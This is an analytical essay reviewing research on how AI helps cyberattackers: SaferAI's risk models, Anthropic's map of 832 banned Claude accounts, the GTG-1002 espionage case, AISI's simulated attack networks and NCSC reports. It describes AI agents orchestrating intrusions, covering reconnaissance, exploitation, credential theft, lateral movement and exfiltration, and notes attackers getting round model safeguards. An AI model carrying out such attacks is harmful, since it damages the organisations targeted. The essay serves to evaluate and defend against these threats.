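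In some scenarios, SaferAI sensibly fixed reconnaissance and resource development at 100%, because an attacker who finds no target or has no tools never starts. That failure should be counted in the number of attempts. But AI can also improve the quality of this work. If it helps a criminal research an employee and write a more convincing email, the benefit shows up as better initial access. A low score for reconnaissance therefore does not contradict DeepMind's finding that weaponization and reconnaissance cost attackers most. The ransomware scenario also cannot show whether DeepMind's claim about evasion is right, because SaferAI counted the work of hiding under other tactics.

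### Simulated experts and apparent falls in risk

The ransomware scenario is the only one where the simulated experts can be compared with human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often much lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

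The human estimates may be wrong. One of the nine people gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. But a tenfold disagreement in the only scenario with a human comparison makes it hard to trust the size of the uplift in the other eight scenarios.

The models may even get the direction of AI's effect wrong in some scenarios. In two of them, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts attributed this to unreliable tools misleading skilled attackers and slowing them down. That could happen, but a top state unit would presumably stop using a tool that made its work worse.

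Murray and colleagues suggest that a statistical effect also contributed to these two falls. For example, an attack without AI might have a 90% chance of causing $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of causing $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If a simulated expert rates the typical attack as slightly worse with AI but leaves out the rare $20 million loss, its estimate might be $1.2 million. Average harm would then appear to fall by more than half, although the estimate was meant to show a rise. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hindered attackers.

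### Whether the numbers are worth having

SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions. It argues that they are still worth publishing because explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which words such as "high risk" do not. Murray and colleagues add in their methods paper that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and actual losses barely change, reviewers can see that something is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" uplift could fit almost any outcome. There is still little data on losses caused by AI to check such predictions against.

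A simpler method would be to show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. They could allow for things that the formula leaves out. For instance, a more profitable attack attracts more criminals, and companies that lose money improve their defences. SaferAI holds defences constant in its models and assumes that attackers can get round an AI's safeguards. Experts' agreement on each narrow question gives little reason to trust the result if they would reject the formula that combines their answers.

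On the other hand, two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and a single total doesn't show which step to defend. It would make sense to collect both kinds of estimate and investigate when they differ. Murray and colleagues think their results can already help to set priorities, if not exact thresholds. That seems fair for the ransomware scenario, where people made the estimates, but less so for the others, which relied on simulated experts that may have got the direction wrong in two cases out of eight.

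### A model of phishing that includes defenders

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, like SaferAI, use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the state of one changes the probabilities of others. They point out that SaferAI's version treats each step as either a success or a failure and so misses partial successes, such as when an intruder gets in but leaves traces that make later steps harder.

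Their own example, on phishing, combines the attacker's advantages, such as AI's command of language, with defences such as email filters to estimate the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. It only illustrates how such a model could work, and it ends well before any money is lost. But it accounts for defenders, and a researcher could update it as attackers and defenders improve.

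Jackson and colleagues also use more direct evidence about phishing than Cybench or BountyBench can provide. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written automatically. Emails by human experts did equally well, while only 12% of recipients clicked on links in ordinary phishing emails. AI mainly gives experts throughput uplift here, but it gives capability uplift to beginners who could previously send only ordinary phishing emails. The model should also include defences, because in the same experiment Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a detector, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones.

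## Anthropic's map of 832 banned accounts and the problem of chained attacks

SaferAI's experts had to infer from test scores how attackers would use AI. Anthropic can see some of that use directly, because attackers send requests to its Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

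Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts during the year. The researchers kept those with enough detail to show what the attacker was doing, summarised each one, and matched the behaviour in the summaries to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

### What the accounts used AI for

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
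|---|---|
| Defense evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from local systems | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling security software | About 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of all observations. Adding privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact brought the total to only 8.7%. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to prepare an attack, and that far fewer use it once they are inside a network and have to react to what they find.

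The distinction between early and late use is less clear than this suggests. More than half of the accounts used AI to collect data from local systems, which normally happens late in an attack. This is probably because a request for a data-stealing program can count as both malware development and data collection, even if the person asking has not broken into anything yet.

The 6.5% figure for lateral movement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 832 got into a network. If only 100 did, the 54 who used AI for lateral movement would be more than half of those who had the chance.

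Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches used an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 actors over 11 months, so its results do not independently confirm Anthropic's. According to Security Point Break (2026), the median actor used AI for 15 techniques, and a few used it for 40 or 50. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. In a passage quoted by CGTN (2026), Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that it helped attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon added that this judgement might be obsolete by the time it was published.

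The 2.5% figure is good evidence that these attackers mostly wanted help with ordinary methods. It is weaker evidence that AI produces no new methods, because ATT&CK lists behaviour that somebody has already seen, and an analyst who meets a new trick will tend to file it under the nearest existing technique. The figure also doesn't rule out capability uplift, because a beginner who uses AI to carry out a common technique for the first time has gained a new ability.

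### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clear the attacker's intent is, their technical skill, any intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection by Anthropic.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for interfaces that let it act automatically.
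- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers actual or possible consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and human investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Anthropic added the scores because it wanted to know which cases deserved attention, including those where a factor was missing or unclear. Suppose an attacker with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but investigators find no victim. The account might score 25 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying these gives zero, while adding them gives 55, which is above the average of 46.8.

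Guru and colleagues also give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. The user means no harm, but the company would still want to know about it.

Because the score is a sum, an account can score high without getting much help from AI. A skilled and clearly malicious attacker with important victims could in principle reach 65 points even if the model contributed nothing. Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. They are less careful about uplift, and sometimes treat the highest-scoring accounts as the ones that gained most from AI.

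The number of techniques an account used and its level of technical skill, two familiar signs of a dangerous attacker, were poor guides to its risk score. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score, accounting for about 7% of the variation, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28, accounting for about 8%. Because skill is part of the score, the researchers removed it from the score before calculating the skill correlation. They also ranked all the accounts again without it, and the order barely changed.

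Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this small difference to AI now doing the technical work for beginners. That may be right, but asking for help with a technique takes much less skill than carrying it out, and the counts do not show how well the help worked. Claude graded the actors' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who writes careless prompts could look like a beginner. Such errors would make the link between skill and risk look weaker than it is.

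### Why use does not show uplift

The 560 accounts that used AI for malware development could include people who would otherwise have bought the same malware, people who would have written it more slowly, and people who would have given up. Only the last group got capability uplift, and the study has no baseline to show how large that group was. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced operation. But analysts then counted what intruders had done to their victims, and counting what people ask a chatbot for will give a longer list.

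Like DeepMind's 12,000 misuse attempts, the sample excludes people who run downloaded models privately. It also excludes attackers who used Claude without being caught and those whose activity was too sparse to map, so it probably underrepresents the most careful attackers.

The finding that drew the most attention was a rise in the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher, from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Anthropic presents this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous.

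Part of the rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If investigators became better at finding serious attackers, or at documenting what they did, the average banned account would look worse even if attackers had not changed. The score also includes how much the model can help, so a more capable Claude could raise the rating of an identical request. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would not show that attackers had become more ambitious. A modest rise in scores can also move many accounts from low to medium risk if they were already close to the threshold.

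Anthropic also says that attackers shifted their use of AI towards later stages of the attack. Between the two halves of the year, use for discovering accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and use for automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6% and use for developing capabilities such as malware fell by 12%. These changes all fit the shift, but they are small, and most use of AI was still in preparation. The longer report describes the numbers better than the shorter summary does. It calls the shift "subtle" and says that the most common techniques changed little, that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and that the concentration of AI use in the early stages "remained stable" throughout.

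### Lateral movement and the score's own weights

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average score of 56.4, about 10 points above the overall average.

Some of that gap may be built into the score. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and planting remote-control programs on web servers as activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If the score gives extra points for lateral movement, accounts that used it score higher by definition. Even without an explicit weight, moving through a network could raise the threat points, because it takes expertise, and the impact points, because it usually means there is a real victim.

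The researchers tested for this kind of circularity with technical skill, but they do not report a similar test for lateral movement. A useful test would remove every point in the score that depends on the techniques used, then check whether the 54 accounts still stood out. They might well. Someone who needs help inside a compromised network is closer to causing harm than someone who is still writing malware, so there are good reasons to rate that person as more dangerous. But the score already includes that judgement, at least in part, so it cannot be used as evidence for it.

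The risk score gives more points for using Claude through automated interfaces or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Yet accounts that used only the ordinary chat interface had much the same scores. Either the extra points are too few to matter, or the chat accounts gained more points on other parts of the score.

### An espionage group with an ordinary list of techniques

The strongest objection to counting techniques comes from one of Anthropic's own cases. In November 2025 the company reported that it had disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

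The group stood out for its orchestration, connecting Claude Code to common security-testing tools so that the model could run them and decide what to try next. According to Guru and colleagues, the AI mapped the targets' systems, exploited a flaw in a public-facing server, collected login credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud network. It adapted when it met unexpected systems, and it gathered tens of thousands of internal records for removal. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final step of copying the data out.

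A list of techniques cannot show whether a person or software carried them out, or how quickly and widely. One attacker might work through 30 techniques by hand in a single network over a month, while another's software works through the same 30 in ten networks in a weekend. Their entries in ATT&CK could be identical. The attack chain has the same gap, because it describes the order of the stages but not who or what connects them.

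Orchestration may not be the reason for GTG-1002's score of 100, though. The group also had state backing, clear intent and important victims, which would have earned it a high score even if people had done everything by hand. The case for orchestration rests on what investigators saw the AI do, which is stronger evidence than the score.

ATT&CK had no technique number for this behaviour when the study came out. Anthropic proposed new categories that would span the existing tactics and cover, for example, how an AI chooses targets or the next step, and said it was in discussions with MITRE. MITRE's recorded campaigns now include an AI-assisted breach, but a campaign entry describes a single operation and gives analysts no label for orchestration in other attacks. The 15th tactic, which came from splitting defense evasion in two, does not provide one either. Orchestration would fit awkwardly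 as a tactic because it is a way of pursuing several goals in turn rather than a single goal.

A new label for orchestration would also be hard to apply. Anthropic could see the group's instructions to Claude and the model's replies, but a victim's investigators usually see only what happened on their own machines. They may have to guess from the speed and pattern of the activity whether a person or a program made the decisions. The label might have few documented examples unless AI companies keep publishing what they find.

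### Tests of whole attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, directly tests whether models can link the stages of an attack. It builds simulated networks and gives a model a goal that takes a long series of connected steps to reach.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two such networks. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attempt improved its performance by a roughly equal amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money to spend on computing power could therefore get further with the same model.

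| Simulated network | Task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, later version: 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version: 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Takeover of the research section of a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: all 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

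An earlier version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI noted that the later version's better results came without a new model release. It cautioned in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

Zero Energy comes closer to answering that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The models received a goal and no further help. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. According to Zorz's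 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These costs are tiny compared with the roughly $2,000 a day for an expert's work in DeepMind's survey. The two OpenAI models also linked the steps of an attack in every completed run. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to do this a year earlier, though Google's tests were different.

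The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get from the models. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. Some built-in Windows protections were off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most organisations' networks.

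A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the network's outer edge, which AISI had not intended. The result is therefore better evidence about the later stages of an attack than about getting in. It is still striking, because in 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help least with lateral movement, and Anthropic found few attackers using AI for it.

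AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It could add a baseline simply by giving human experts the same network and recording how many succeed, how long they take and what their time costs. Anthropic's study also lacks this baseline.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

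### Familiar weaknesses, found faster

A week earlier, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), written by staff at the same agency, the NCSC, had described much less exotic attacks that were already happening. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs for orchestrating AI agents, originally designed for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one framework to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

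The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Whitehouse (2026) also calls the flaws well understood in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, but warns that the speed and number of attacks could overwhelm organisations.

This is consistent with the Zero Energy result. AISI tested two of the strongest models with their safeguards off, while the attackers the NCSC observed mostly used cheaper ones. Those attackers also had little reason to attempt original research on hardened networks when so many easier targets were available.

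The NCSC nevertheless describes the frameworks as giving "an uplift in capability". Most of what it describes is throughput uplift, but the two kinds of uplift are hard to separate when software can search a target exhaustively. Suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet, and one of them has a forgotten password that anyone could exploit. An attacker with time to check 20 of them has a 10% chance of finding it. Software that checks all 200 will find it every time. The chance of breaking into that company rises tenfold, even though the attacker has learned no new technique.

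So much checking is noisy, and the NCSC says that defenders can easily detect the current frameworks, although later ones may be stealthier. Zero Energy could not test how much this matters, because nobody was watching for GPT-6.2 Astra on the network, where it typically worked for more than 15 hours.
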